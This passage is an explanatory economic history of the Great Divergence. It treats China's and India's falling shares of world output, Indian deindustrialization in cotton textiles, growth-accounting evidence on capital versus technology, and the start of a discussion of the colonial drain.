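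### The American rise took share from everyone

The United States' share of world output rose by more than 25 percentage points between 1820 and 1950, so the combined share of all other economies fell from 98.2 percent to 72.7. If those economies had kept the same relative sizes, each would have lost about 26 percent of its share. That alone would have cut China's share from 32.9 percent to 24.3 and India's from 16.0 to 11.9.

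Including the United States in the world total accounts for only about 15 percent of the decline in China's share, measured in logarithms, and, after the border correction, about a quarter of the decline in India's. Without the United States, China's share still falls from 33.5 percent in 1820 to 6.3 percent in 1950. Western Europe's share, calculated the same way, rises from 23.5 percent in 1820 to 40.7 percent in 1913, then falls to 36.0 percent in 1950.

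Population accounts for even more of the American rise than of the Chinese decline. The US population grew from about 10 million in 1820 to 152 million in 1950. Measured in logarithms, about two-thirds of the increase in the country's share of world output came from its growing share of world population, and a third from rising income per person relative to the world average. American income per person rose from $1,257 to $9,561, but the world average rose too. A country with a fixed territory and little immigration could have matched American productivity and still had a far smaller share of world output.

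Western Europe also lost share, falling from 33.0 percent in 1913 to 26.2 in 1950. About half of this loss can be attributed to the American rise, and the rest to growth elsewhere, including the Soviet Union and Latin America, while two wars were destroying European output. Western Europe's average gap over those 37 years was 0.9 points, close to India's average over 130 years. In the formula, the duration of the gap matters as much as its size. If Western Europe's gap had lasted as long as India's, its share would have fallen from a third of world output to about 13 percent.

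Britain's share of world output peaked much earlier than that of Western Europe as a whole. Among the dates in the table, it was highest in 1870, at 9.0 percent. By 1950 it had fallen to 6.5 percent, even though British output had more than tripled, because that output grew only 0.4 percentage points a year more slowly than the world's. The average British income in 1950 was still more than three times the world average.

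### When China's share was rising, 1700 to 1820

Changes in a country's share of world output can be a poor guide to whether it is succeeding or in trouble. By Maddison's estimates, China's output grew by 0.85 percent a year between 1700 and 1820, while Western Europe's grew by 0.56 percent, and China's share of world output rose from 22 percent to 33 percent. An observer who knew only these totals would have expected China to keep pulling away from Europe, but China lost about half of its share within the next fifty years.

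All of China's growth came from population. In Western Europe, income per person rose from 998 dollars to 1,204, and in Britain from 1,250 to 1,706. Economists call growth through more people and more land extensive, and growth in output per person intensive. Maddison describes China as having extensive growth in the centuries before 1820, and Europe as having mild intensive growth. The totals in the table include both kinds.

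World share would still be a poor measure of success with a different estimate for 1700. In Solar's corrected series, China's share held steady or rose slightly while the average person there became a third poorer.

Urbanization is better evidence of which economy was changing. In the year 1000, about 3 percent of Chinese people lived in towns of more than 10,000, and Europe had only four such towns. By 1800, after eight centuries of population growth, China's urban share had risen only to 3.8 percent, while Western Europe's had reached 10.6 percent. Maddison treats a rising urban share as a sign that farmers are producing a growing surplus beyond their own subsistence, which frees other people to work outside farming.

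India's share fell from 24 percent to 16 between 1700 and 1820, and some of that loss was a side effect of China's growing population. In a world total without China, India's share falls from 31 percent to 24, a loss of about a quarter instead of a third. Maddison has Indian income per person almost unchanged, at 550 dollars in 1700 and 533 in 1820, while *India and the great divergence* has it falling steadily. But even if Indians had stayed just as productive, India could have lost some of its share because China's population nearly tripled without China becoming any richer per person.

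## India's lost share of world manufacturing

India's share of world manufacturing fell much further than its share of total output, which includes farming, the occupation of most Indians throughout this period. Historians call this deindustrialization, but the word covers three claims: that India's share of world manufacturing fell, that a smaller share of Indians worked in industry, or that Indian workshops and factories produced less than before. The first can be true even if the other two are false, and people on both sides of the long debate about India have used evidence for one claim to support another.

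### Bairoch's series

The usual source for the first claim is Paul Bairoch's 1982 article *International Industrialization Levels from 1750 to 1980*. He estimated manufacturing per person, including handicrafts, on an index where Britain in 1900 is 100. Two Macmillan textbook pages, *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* and *A History of Western Society*, reprint the estimates below. India's share covers the whole subcontinent.

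| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world manufacturing (percent): India | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| United Kingdom | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| Manufacturing per person (Britain in 1900 = 100): India | 7 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| China | 8 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Britain | 10 | 16 | 64 | 87 | 100 |

By 1913 the index stood at 115 for Britain, 3 for China and 2 for India.

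As with total output, India and China had large shares of world manufacturing in 1750 because they had large populations. Together they made more than half of the total, though they made slightly less per person than Britain.

Nobody counted what Indian workshops produced in 1750. Even for cotton, India's largest industry, statistics of yarn and cloth output begin only at the end of the nineteenth century, so Bairoch must have inferred his early figures from scattered evidence. Maddison thought Bairoch's source notes were weakest for Asia, and the Macmillan textbook calls the data "far from perfect". The index is also too coarse to show small movements. A value of 1 could stand for anything from 0.5 to 1.5, so the apparent halving of India's index value between 1880 and 1900, and its doubling by 1913, may be mostly due to rounding.

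The long fall in India's share is too large for such errors to explain. Under the growth-gap formula, Bairoch's shares imply that Indian manufacturing grew about 2.7 percentage points a year more slowly than the rest of the world's between 1800 and 1900. If India's true share in 1800 was only half of Bairoch's estimate, the gap would still be nearly 2 points. For India's total output, the gap between 1820 and 1913 was only 0.9 points. China's two gaps are much closer, at 2.0 points for manufacturing and 1.7 for total output.

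### How Lancashire undercut Indian cotton

India was the world's main producer of cotton textiles until the late eighteenth century, and it sold them across Asia, Africa and Europe. Its main advantage was cheap labour. Broadberry and Gupta, in *Cotton Textiles And The Great Divergence*, explain how Britain overcame it by comparing what the labour in a given amount of cloth cost in each country:

Britain's relative labour cost = relative wage ÷ relative output per worker

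Around 1770 a Lancashire handloom weaver earned about nine shillings a week and an Indian weaver one shilling and sixpence, so the British wage was six times as high. British output per worker was perhaps two and a half times as high, because one man worked a loom in Lancashire while two or three worked one in India. The labour in British cloth therefore cost about 2.4 times as much as the labour in Indian cloth. By 1820 the British wage was 5.2 times the Indian wage, but British output per worker was about 16 times as high, so the labour in British cloth cost about a third as much.

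The estimate that British output per worker was 16 times the Indian level is indirect. The real price of British cotton exports fell by a factor of 6.5 between the early 1770s and the early 1820s, and Broadberry and Gupta treat that fall as British productivity growth. They also assume that Indian productivity did not change. But British output per worker only had to exceed 5.2 times the Indian level for Britain to gain the advantage, so their conclusion holds unless the estimate is about three times too high.

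Most of the early gain came in spinning. Samuel Crompton's mule, a 1779 machine that spun many threads at once, took about 2,000 hours of labour to spin 100 pounds of cotton into fine yarn. By 1825 an automatic mule took 135 hours. Ideas for India's *Falling behind India under colonial rule* compares the mule's 2,000 hours with 10,000 for an Indian hand spinner, but the Indian figure is for coarser yarn. A rough estimate for fine Indian yarn is 50,000 hours, which would be 25 times the mule's labour in 1780. Weaving changed more slowly, and power looms became commercially practical only in the 1820s.

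Rising costs in Britain delayed the effect on India. Demand from the new mills drove up the price of raw cotton, which in 1792–93 cost almost five times as much in Britain as in India. Thirty years later, it cost only about a quarter more in Britain. India lost its most distant markets first. In the mid-1780s Britain imported £1.3 million of Indian cotton cloth a year and exported £0.8 million of its own. Twenty years later it imported £0.8 million and exported £16 million. Indian and British cottons shared the West African market about equally until after the Napoleonic Wars, when British cloth pulled well ahead.

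Within India, shipping costs protected local producers for longer. By one contemporary estimate that Broadberry and Gupta use, British cloth had about 4 percent of the Indian market in the early 1830s, 35 percent in the late 1850s and 58 percent in 1880–81.

### Whether the decline began in India

Clingingsmith and Williamson (2008), in *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th century India*, date the start of the decline to about 1750, before British machines could have caused it. They attribute the early decline to conditions within India. As the Mughal empire broke up and droughts became more frequent, farming suffered and grain became more expensive. Textile workers spent much of their pay on grain, so their money wages had to rise, which made Indian cloth less competitive. In the early nineteenth century, they argue, British productivity growth became the main cause by driving down the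 world price of cloth.

Weavers' earnings offer some support for the first cause. Indian earnings rose by about a third between 1770 and 1790, from one shilling and sixpence a week to two shillings. But Lancashire earnings rose by nearly half, so India's wage advantage grew. The East India Company also shipped about as many pieces of textiles a year to Britain from its three main Indian centres in 1790–92 as in 1771–74, a little over 900,000. Dearer grain had evidently not lost India the British market by then.

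The Company may have hurt weavers in other ways. After 1760, it sometimes offered Bengal weavers less than their costs, and it could not buy all the cloth it wanted. This is consistent with rising grain prices at a time when world prices limited what the Company could pay, but also with the Company's power as a dominant buyer that had recently become the government. The economic historian Tirthankar Roy finds too little evidence to accept or reject an eighteenth-century supply shock. Bairoch's index for India falls only from 7 to 6 between 1750 and 1800, which is too small a change to settle the question.

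### What happened to Indian cloth output

British cloth could take more than half of the Indian market without Indian output falling much, if Indians bought more cloth in total. Roy (2011), in *Consumption of cotton cloth in India, 1795-1940*, tested this by estimating Indian cloth output from the supply of raw cotton. He multiplied the area under cotton by a yield of 90 pounds an acre and subtracted exports. He then deducted a tenth for quilts and other uses and a quarter of the rest for waste in spinning, added net imports of yarn, and converted the total into cloth. For the later years he used records of yarn.

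| Cloth in India (million yards) | 1820 | 1840 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 | 1920 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian handlooms | 1,065 | 1,026 | 1,035 | 677 | 646 | 931 | 1,945 |
| Indian mills | 0 | 0 | 0 | 122 | 421 | 1,563 | 3,905 |
| Imports | 26 | 199 | 825 | 1,334 | 2,005 | 1,511 | 579 |

On these figures, Indian cloth output fell by a quarter between 1820 and 1880 and returned to its 1820 level by 1900. Imports mostly added to what Indians wore. Cloth consumption per person rose from about 5 square yards in 1820 to 11 in 1900, but this is poor evidence about incomes in general because cloth had become much cheaper.

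Handloom output fell by about 40 percent before it recovered. Handlooms survived partly because weavers could buy the machine-made yarn that was ruining hand spinners. Yarn was a weaver's largest expense, and its price had collapsed. Before the railways, the cost of carrying goods inland also sheltered weavers from imports. Output per handloom weaver also rose in the early twentieth century. By 1940 handlooms were producing nearly twice as much cloth as in 1820, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Lancashire's mills had destroyed the craft.

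Roy's early figures are much less reliable than his later ones. He had no count of the cotton area in 1820, so he took his figure for 1840 and added a little land to allow for the yarn that India later imported. The near-constant output between those dates is therefore largely an assumption. For 1860, he raised the area that district officers had reported by nearly half, because the returns for two large regions looked implausibly low. His method comes close to an independent estimate for 1900, with 330 million pounds of yarn against 353 million, but that tests the method for a year when the records were already fairly good.

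Even so, Roy's figures are hard to reconcile with Bairoch's. If India's per-head index fell from 6 to 1 while its population grew from about 200 million to 294 million, total Indian manufacturing fell by about three-quarters during the nineteenth century, or by 60 percent if rounding exaggerated the drop as much as possible. Even Roy's highest estimate for 1795 and his lowest for 1900 imply that cloth output fell by only a quarter. If cotton was half of Indian manufacturing, nearly all the other crafts would have had to vanish for the total to fall by even 60 percent. Bairoch probably put Indian manufacturing too low in 1900, too high in 1800, or both.

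India would have lost most of its share of world manufacturing even if its output had stayed constant. By Bairoch's estimates, world manufacturing nearly quadrupled between 1800 and 1900, which alone would have reduced India's share from about 20 percent to about 5 percent.

### Tariffs

Britain had protected its own textile makers when Indian cloth was cheaper. Parliament banned imports of printed Indian calicoes in 1701 and of most plain ones in 1721, except for re-export, and kept the restrictions in various forms until 1774. Patrick O'Brien and colleagues have argued that this gave the young British cotton industry an important boost. Broadberry and Gupta think it made little difference because traders evaded the bans. They add that effective bans might even have delayed mechanization by making it less urgent.

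India's colonial government did not protect Indian industry in the same way. Nagar (2024), in *Essays in the Economic History of India*, describes its policy as free trade until the 1920s. In 1882 the government abolished the remaining duties on imported cotton goods, which Lancashire manufacturers had long opposed. When it needed the revenue again in the 1890s, it put a 3.5 percent duty on imported cloth and an equal excise on cloth from Indian mills, so that the duty would give the mills no advantage. The excise lasted until 1925.

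In the early nineteenth century, when India had no steam-powered mills, a tariff would have helped hand spinners and weavers mainly by making Indians pay more for cloth. A later tariff could have sped up the building of mills and given them a larger market. Between 1920 and 1940, when India had protective tariffs, cloth imports fell by more than 60 percent and Indian mill output rose two and a half times. But mill output had grown even faster in the previous twenty years without protection, helped by the First World War, which interrupted British exports.

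If India had made all the cloth it imported in 1900, its cloth output would have been about three times as large. That is an upper limit, since Indians would have bought less cloth at higher prices, but tariff policy could still explain a sizeable part of the lost share. Tariffs would not have recovered India's export markets. The United States protected its cotton industry with high tariffs throughout the nineteenth century, and its mills won much of the home market but never competed abroad for long. To the extent that tariffs mattered, India lost share both because Britain grew faster and because India had already lost the power to set its own policy.

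### Jobs in spinning and weaving

The best-known evidence that industry employed a shrinking share of Indians comes from Amiya Kumar Bagchi. In 1976 he compared Francis Buchanan-Hamilton's 1809–13 survey of the Bihar districts along the Ganges, made for the East India Company, with the 1901 census of the same districts. He found that the share of the population depending on industry fell from 18.6 percent to 8.5 percent.

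That comparison has a serious weakness, because many of the people in the early survey were women who spun yarn for part of the day. Roy points out that textiles employed many part-time workers alongside full-time ones, which makes employment counts unreliable. A woman who spun for two hours a day and a man who wove for ten can each be counted as one industrial worker. A later study of Bengal suggests that fewer jobs disappeared there than earlier calculations had implied.

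Converting output into hours of work avoids part of this problem. Buchanan-Hamilton reckoned that a woman spinning full time could clean and spin two and a half pounds of cotton a month, or 30 pounds a year. Roy estimates that Indians spun 161 million pounds of yarn by hand in 1820. That would have taken about 215 million pounds of cotton and the equivalent of some seven million full-time spinners, in a population of 205 million. Far more women than that must have spun part time. By 1900, according to Roy, almost all of this work had disappeared.

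Indian mills were by then a larger threat to hand spinners than imported yarn. They produced 81 million pounds of yarn in 1880 and 353 million in 1900, while yarn imports stayed at 33 million. At the output per worker of an English mill in 1825, spinning all the mills' yarn in 1900 would have taken perhaps 200,000 workers. A tariff that brought more mills to India would have raised its industrial output but replaced millions of hand spinners with a few hundred thousand factory workers.

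Recent work supports the same conclusion. In a thesis, Alexander Nagar uses a model of the whole economy to separate the effects of trade from those of technology, and concludes that technology was the main driver of employment in Indian textiles. *Indian deindustrialization revisited* (Nagar, 2026), published in *The Economic History Review* in August, gives new estimates of employment in hand spinning and weaving from 1800 to 1940. The estimates combine the cotton and yarn that workers used with plausible figures for output per worker. They still depend on how much a spinner or weaver could produce in a day, but they don't depend on how a census classified workers.

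The evidence strongly supports deindustrialization in the first of its three meanings, a fall in India's share of world manufacturing. It also supports the second, a fall in industry's share of Indian employment, caused mainly by the disappearance of hand spinning, though the size of that fall is uncertain. It does not support the third, a lasting fall in absolute output, for cotton, the only industry with usable output estimates for the whole century. Indian cloth production fell by perhaps a quarter before 1880, then recovered and grew well beyond its earlier level.

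## Capital accumulation or technology adoption as the source of the growth gap

Lancashire's machine-spun cotton undercut Indian cotton because the machines were far better than a hand wheel, but mill owners also had to save or borrow the money to buy them. Growth usually needs both new techniques and investment. In the earlier two-owner example, the spender lost share only by consuming too much, so the example fits the history only if investment opened most of the gap. If new techniques opened most of it, China and India could have saved far more and still fallen behind, because the extra savings would have bought more hoes and handlooms.

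### How growth accounting separates the two

Economists estimate the two contributions with growth accounting, a method that Robert Solow set out in 1957. They take the growth of capital (buildings, machines, tools and livestock) and of labour, weight each by its share of national income, and subtract both from the growth of output. The remainder is growth in total factor productivity (TFP):

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

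Suppose output grows by 3 percent a year, capital by 4 percent and labour by 1 percent, and capital receives 30 percent of income. Capital then contributes 1.2 percentage points of growth and labour 0.7, which leaves 1.1 for TFP. Output per worker grows by 2 percent a year, of which growth in capital per worker contributes 0.9 points and TFP 1.1.

Capital's share of income limits how much saving can raise output. If that share is one-third and techniques stay the same, doubling capital per worker raises output per worker by only 26 percent. As Dwight Perkins remarked about Chinese farming, a man can use only one hoe at a time. The two-owner example ignored this limit by assuming that the reinvestor earned 20 percent on every addition, however large the business became. That assumption may fit an economy where machines can replace workers, but no nineteenth-century economy was like that.

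### Growth accounts for Britain and the Yangzi delta

Broadberry and Zhai (2025), in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, apply this method to Britain, Holland, China and the Yangzi delta. They add land and education to the inputs and, for Britain, the number of days that people worked each year. Multiplying their growth rates by their weights gives these contributions:

| Contribution to growth of output per person (percentage points a year) | Britain, 1690s–1830s | Yangzi delta, 1690s–1840s | Britain, 1830s–1860s |
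|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed capital | 0.04 | −0.05 | 0.51 |
| Education and days worked | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Land | −0.10 | −0.07 | −0.12 |
| TFP | 0.31 | −0.13 | 0.36 |
| Total (subject to rounding) | 0.34 | −0.23 | 1.11 |

Up to the 1830s, output per person grew 0.57 percentage points a year faster in Britain than in the Yangzi delta. Total factor productivity accounts for about three-quarters of that difference and fixed capital for about 15 percent.

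Between the 1830s and the 1860s, however, fixed capital contributed almost half of British growth per person and TFP only a third. China was also losing world share quickly in these decades, so accumulation mattered more during the main fall in its share than when the gap first opened.

Broadberry and Zhai had no direct count of Chinese capital, so their figures can't show whether China invested too little. They assumed capital grew at the same rate as output. They also give a low alternative, based on irrigation works, and a high one, in which capital grows as fast as the population. For China as a whole between the 1690s and 1840s, the low alternative would change TFP growth from −0.10 percent a year to about −0.05, and the high one would change it to about −0.16. Chinese productivity was not growing in any of the three cases, but capital's contribution to the growth gap remains an assumption.

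TFP also measures more than technology. In Holland it fell by 0.95 percent a year between the 1620s and the 1660s, or nearly a third in total, and Dutch technical knowledge surely did not shrink by that much. Because TFP is whatever the other figures leave unexplained, it includes the effects of lost markets and data errors as well as changes in technique. It also rises when people leave farming for more productive work. Agriculture's share of the English labour force fell from 58 percent in 1500 to 32 percent in 1800, while the share of Chinese men working in farming hardly changed between 1734 and 1898.

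### Coal, American land and expensive labour

In *The Great Divergence*, Kenneth Pomeranz explains the gap mainly by natural resources. Before industrialization, people got their food, fibre, building timber and fuel from the land, and by the eighteenth century the densely settled parts of both China and Europe were running short of land. Britain escaped this shortage because it could burn coal instead of wood and import cotton, sugar, grain and timber from the Americas. Pomeranz thinks China's technology, markets and institutions were not far behind Europe's, but China had no comparable way to relieve its land shortage.

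High TFP growth in Britain is compatible with a benefit from American land. The growth accounts count only land cultivated in Britain, so any benefit from American fields is included in the residual, which is measured as TFP growth.

More land would normally raise output only once, so Pomeranz also needs to explain why growth continued. Aoki (2022) offers a mathematical explanation in *A Pomeranzian Growth Theory of the Great Divergence*. In the model, everyone initially has to farm to eat, and people make cloth and tools at home in their spare time without getting better at it. A large increase in land lets some of them manufacture full time. Learning by doing raises their productivity, and the better tools they sell to farmers free still more people from farming. A sudden fall in population has a similar effect because it leaves more land for each survivor, but Aoki finds that this effect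 is smaller than that of coal and American imports.

The model shows that the argument is coherent, but it assumes the step that most needs evidence, which is that manufacturing productivity begins to grow at a fixed rate as soon as anyone manufactures full time. China had specialized potters and had exported porcelain in large quantities since the Song dynasty, but this did not lead to an industrial revolution.

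The dates are also a problem for the argument from coal and American land. Broadberry and Zhai note that Pomeranz himself has since accepted that the divergence began in the eighteenth century. In their figures, British TFP was already growing by 0.49 percent a year between the 1640s and the 1690s, long before steam engines or American cotton could have mattered much. Coal and American land probably help to explain why British growth didn't run into a shortage of fuel and fibre later on, but they are less convincing as the reason it began.

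Robert Allen's *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) uses prices to explain where new technology was developed and adopted. British workers were expensive and British coal was cheap, so a machine that used capital and coal to save labour could pay for itself in Britain and lose money elsewhere. British inventors therefore had a reason to develop such machines, while producers in low-wage countries had a reason to ignore them until later improvements made them cheaper to run. On this account, it was sensible for an Indian merchant in 1790 to keep his money in handloom weaving.

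Critics have challenged Allen's wage figures. Judy Stephenson found that the day rates recorded for London building workers were what contractors charged customers, and the workers received 20 to 30 percent less. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider found that hand spinners, whose work the first cotton machines replaced, earned very little. Allen has disputed both findings.

If the critics are right, it becomes harder to explain why Britain invented the machines before France or the Netherlands did. The comparison with Asia can tolerate much larger errors in the wage estimates. Reducing the estimate of a Lancashire weaver's wage around 1770 by a quarter would lower it from six times the Indian wage to four and a half times.

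### The same cotton machines with more workers

By 1910 cheap labour no longer justified avoiding cotton machinery. In *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?*, Clark (1987) compared mills in countries that used much the same equipment, often from the same British makers. Mill workers' wages averaged 5 dollars a week in Britain, 78 cents in India and 54 cents in China. A mill cost 38 percent more to build in India than in Britain, and 28 percent more in China, but this disadvantage was small compared with the difference in wages.

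Clark then calculated what profits the mills should have made if workers everywhere had handled as many machines as British workers did. He assumed that mills sold at prices that gave British owners a return of 8 percent a year, and that Asian mills ran their machines for the longer hours usual there. Under these assumptions, Indian mills should have earned about 23 percent a year and Chinese mills about 33 percent. Owners who reinvested those profits would have expanded their industries at the same rates without outside money. The Indian industry actually grew by 5 percent a year in the two decades before 1910, and the Chinese industry by 10 percent a year between 1895 and 1915.

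Asian mills did not earn the expected profits because they employed so many more people per machine. A British weaver tended 3.8 plain looms on average, an Indian weaver 1.9 and a Chinese weaver 1.5. In ring spinning, Britain had 625 spindles per worker and India 214. Each Indian spindle also produced slightly less yarn an hour, so an Indian ring spinner produced less than a third as much as a British one. Once Clark allows for the difference in staffing (but not for longer hours), the expected return falls to 10.6 percent in India and 15.5 percent in China.

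Low wages make it worthwhile for a mill to hire more workers only if the extra workers get more out of each machine or save on something else. Clark found no sign that Asian mills got more output per machine hour than British ones in 1910. Even if Chinese mills had got 15 percent more, as they may have done in the 1920s, this would have justified only about a seventh of the extra workers. Mills in low-wage countries also used extra people for doffing, or removing full spools, where more workers do not make the machine run faster.

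It is much less clear why the work needed so many people. Clark rules out differences in technology, management, training and natural ability, and concludes that local culture set the pace of work. Because this conclusion is reached by elimination, it is only as strong as the case against each alternative. In *Work and Efficiency in Cotton Mills*, Gupta finds two of the alternatives more convincing for India: workers may have been too badly fed and housed to work harder, or managers may have failed to see that higher pay and more effort would have been profitable. If poor nutrition held workers back, low productivity was partly a result of poverty rather than a cultural preference for easy work.

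Whichever explanation is right, the mills are good evidence against a simple shortage of saving as the cause. The machines had reached Asia, and investors could buy more of them, but each one earned much less than its price and the local wage would suggest. This evidence covers only one industry at a late date, so it can't show what held back Indian or Chinese farming, where most people worked.

### Saving rates and the movement of capital

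Britain invested a growing share of its output during industrialization, rising from about 6 percent in 1760 to nearly 12 percent in 1831 by Nicholas Crafts's estimate. Its capital stock also grew faster, at 2.87 percent a year in the three decades after the 1830s, compared with 0.95 percent a year between the 1690s and 1830s.

Nobody has comparable figures for China or India in those years. Most estimates for the early twentieth century put investment in both countries between 5 and 10 percent of output. For Qing China, the assumptions in Broadberry and Zhai imply a figure near the top of that range. They assume that capital was worth about two years' output at the start of the dynasty and that 4 percent of it wore out each year. Replacing the worn-out capital would have taken about 8 percent of output, and expanding the stock at their rate of 0.4 percent a year would have taken nearly 1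 percent more. These figures follow from their assumptions and are not a record of what Chinese families saved.

Britain may therefore have invested up to twice as large a share of its income as China or India did. Some of that difference came from Britain's higher income, because families near subsistence can save little.

Clark and Feenstra (2001), in *Technology in the Great Divergence*, found little evidence that a lack of savings was the main obstacle in poor countries before the First World War. If it had been, capital there should have been scarce and lenders should have earned more. Returns on government bonds in nineteen countries varied by up to a factor of two but had no clear relation to income. Between 1870 and 1913, investors in railway bonds earned 6.0 percent in the United States, 3.7 percent in Britain and just under 3.7 percent in India. Outside the thinly populated settler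 countries, poor countries also had about as much railway line per unit of GDP as rich ones.

The Indian railway figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The colonial government guaranteed the bonds, so lenders were judging the government's credit rather than the productivity of Indian railways. Bond returns also don't show what a village weaver paid to borrow.

Poor countries received little foreign capital relative to their populations. Michael Clemens and Jeffrey Williamson found that about two-thirds of British foreign investment before 1914 went to New World regions where labour was scarce, which had a tenth of the world's people, while about a quarter went to Asia and Africa, which had almost two-thirds. This pattern suggests that low wages alone did not attract investment, because a railway or a mill also needed productive workers and customers who could pay.

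This changes how one should read growth accounts. In 1910, British income per person was about eight times India's. The usual method attributes about a third of such gaps to capital and the rest to efficiency, but it treats the amount of capital as if it had nothing to do with efficiency. Clark and Feenstra assume instead that investors move money until it earns the same return everywhere. Leaving land aside, that gives:

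income ratio = (TFP ratio)^(1 ÷ (1 − capital's share))

With a capital share of one-third, income rises with efficiency to the power of 1.5, so an economy that is four times as efficient attracts enough capital to become eight times as rich. Their own estimate, adjusted for land, is that Britain was 4.4 times as efficient as India. On this view, nearly all of the income gap comes from efficiency, and the extra capital is part of its effect. This probably overstates the role of efficiency, because returns to capital were not equal everywhere and people learn to use machines partly by buying them.

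### Late arrival and less intensive use

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, measure technology directly. They follow 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries, from cotton spindles (1779) through railways, telephones and tractors to the internet (1983).

Comin and Mestieri trace how the use of each technology grew over time in each country. The curves have much the same shape but different positions. If a country's curve lies further to the right, the technology arrived later, and this delay is called the adoption lag. If the curve levels off lower down, the country uses the technology less intensively, even after allowing for the size of its economy. Not every series is long or clear enough to separate the lag from the intensity of use, and they kept 1,189 of their 1,841 country-technology pairs.

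Adoption lags averaged 42 years, but fell from 130 years for spindles to 6 for the internet. They shortened almost 40 percent faster in non-Western countries than in Western ones (seventeen rich countries, including the United States, Australia and Japan). But the gap in how intensively the two groups used technologies widened. On the fitted trend, non-Western countries used a technology invented in 1820 about 55 percent as intensively as Western countries did, and one invented in 1983 only about 24 percent as intensively.

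A technology could arrive early and still be little used decades later. A British firm sent a steam-powered spinning mill to Calcutta in 1817, yet Indian mills still made almost none of the country's cloth in 1860.

Comin and Mestieri put these patterns into a growth model to see how they affected incomes. In the model, the best available technology improves by 0.2 percent a year until 1765 and by 2 percent a year afterwards, and countries differ only in how late and how intensively they adopt it. The modelled ratio of Western to non-Western income per person grows by a factor of 2.95 between 1820 and 2000. The actual factor was 3.9, so they say technology accounts for about 75 percent of the divergence, or 79 percent if measured in logarithms. Other reasonable assumptions about the sources of growth give factors between 2.5 and 3.3.

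The causes of divergence differed between the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. In the model, the income ratio grew by 32 percent by 1900. It would have grown by 16 percent if countries had differed only in their adoption lags, so these lags explain about half of the nineteenth-century divergence. In the twentieth century, shorter lags helped poor countries catch up, but differences in how intensively countries used technology more than offset this effect. Without those differences, the model's ratio in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

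The model fits the nineteenth century less closely than the overall result suggests. In the model, Western income per person grows by 0.8 percent a year from 1820 to 1913, compared with 1.2 percent in Maddison's figures. The model also understates growth elsewhere, and its gap between the two groups is again about three-quarters of the actual gap.

These results also don't cleanly separate technology from saving. Many of the series count machines or other equipment, such as computers or telephone lines, so a country that spent less of its income on equipment would appear to use technology less intensively. Comin and Mestieri don't try to explain why intensity diverged, and the obstacles they mention include poor access to credit as well as bad roads and interest groups that block new methods. The 75 percent is best read as the effect of differences in technology together with the investment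 needed to use it.

### What more saving could have done

If China had invested twice as large a share of its income throughout the nineteenth century, with the same population and techniques, its income per person would eventually have been 41 percent higher. This rough estimate uses Solow's standard model with a capital share of one-third. China's share of world output in 1913 would have been about 12 percent instead of 8.8, compared with 33 percent in 1820. Four times as much investment would have raised it only to about 16 percent, and people living so close to subsistence could hardly have managed that.

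Investment had a much larger effect where there were new techniques to invest in. Britain in 1910 would have been about four times as rich as India, instead of eight times, if it had kept its own efficiency but had only India's capital per worker. Capital therefore accounts for about a third of the gap, measured in logarithms, though part of that third arose only because efficient industries made investment worthwhile.

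Reinvestment alone probably explains between a seventh and a third of the divergence in income per person. The lower figure comes from comparing Britain with the Yangzi delta before the 1830s, and the higher one from the comparison with India in 1910. Most of the rest came from techniques that reached China and India decades late or produced much less there.

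## Colonial extraction as a separate cause of lost share

Many Indian writers have argued that India invested too little because Britain took the money that Indians could have invested. Historians call this the drain, a transfer of resources from a colony to the ruling country with no equivalent return.

A drain transfers part of a colony's output to the ruling country, but it does not by itself make the colony grow more slowly. Suppose a colony produces 100 and ships 2 of it to the ruling country for nothing. Its GDP is still 100, because GDP counts goods in the country where they are made. Its share of world output doesn't change, though its people have only 98 to live on and invest. The colony loses share only if losing the 2 makes its output grow more slowly in later years. So even proof that Britain took a great deal from India wouldn't show that this caused India's share to fall.

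### How the transfer worked

Dadabhai Naoroji, a founding member of the Indian National Congress who sat in the British Parliament, made the idea of the drain famous. He blamed India's poverty mainly on the cost of Europeans in government service and on interest that India paid to foreigners. *Drains, Hoards and Foreigners* (Desai, 2004) credits him with pioneering the measurement of India's national income. Others had written about the drain before him, including three Bombay teachers in the 1840s, according to The Juggernaut's *How Much Did British Colonization Cost India?*.

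*The Drain of Wealth*, by the economists Utsa Patnaik and Prabhat Patnaik, dates the start of the substantial drain to 1765, when the East India Company gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal. In its example, a peasant who also weaves pays 100 rupees in tax, and a Company agent then uses 50 rupees of that money to buy cloth and rice from the same peasant. To the peasant this looks like an ordinary sale, but the Company has obtained the goods for nothing. It ships them to Britain, which owes India nothing for them.

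The Company lost its trading monopoly in 1833, and the Crown took over the government of India after the rebellion of 1857. By then the transfer mostly took the form of the Home Charges, the payments that the government of India had to make in Britain. They covered interest on debt, military costs, government stores, and officials' pensions and leave pay. The government collected its taxes in rupees but owed these payments in sterling. From 1861, the British minister for India obtained the sterling by selling council bills:

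1. A foreign buyer of Indian cotton pays sterling to the minister in London and receives a bill for the same value in rupees.
2. The buyer sends the bill to the exporter in India.
3. The exporter cashes the bill at the Indian treasury.
4. The minister spends the sterling on the Home Charges.

India's surplus of exports over imports therefore paid for the Home Charges. Between 1871 and 1901, the surplus was £428.6 million and the spending in England was £428.9 million.

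Patnaik and Patnaik conclude that India's producers received no real payment for the surplus, because the treasury paid them out of their own taxes. The economic historian Roy replies in *Did the British loot India?* that a council bill was an ordinary banker's draft, and that nobody loses money by cashing one. He is right about the exporter, who received the full price. But Indian taxpayers ultimately funded most of the Home Charges, and whether they lost depends on what the minister bought with the sterling.

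### The estimates side by side

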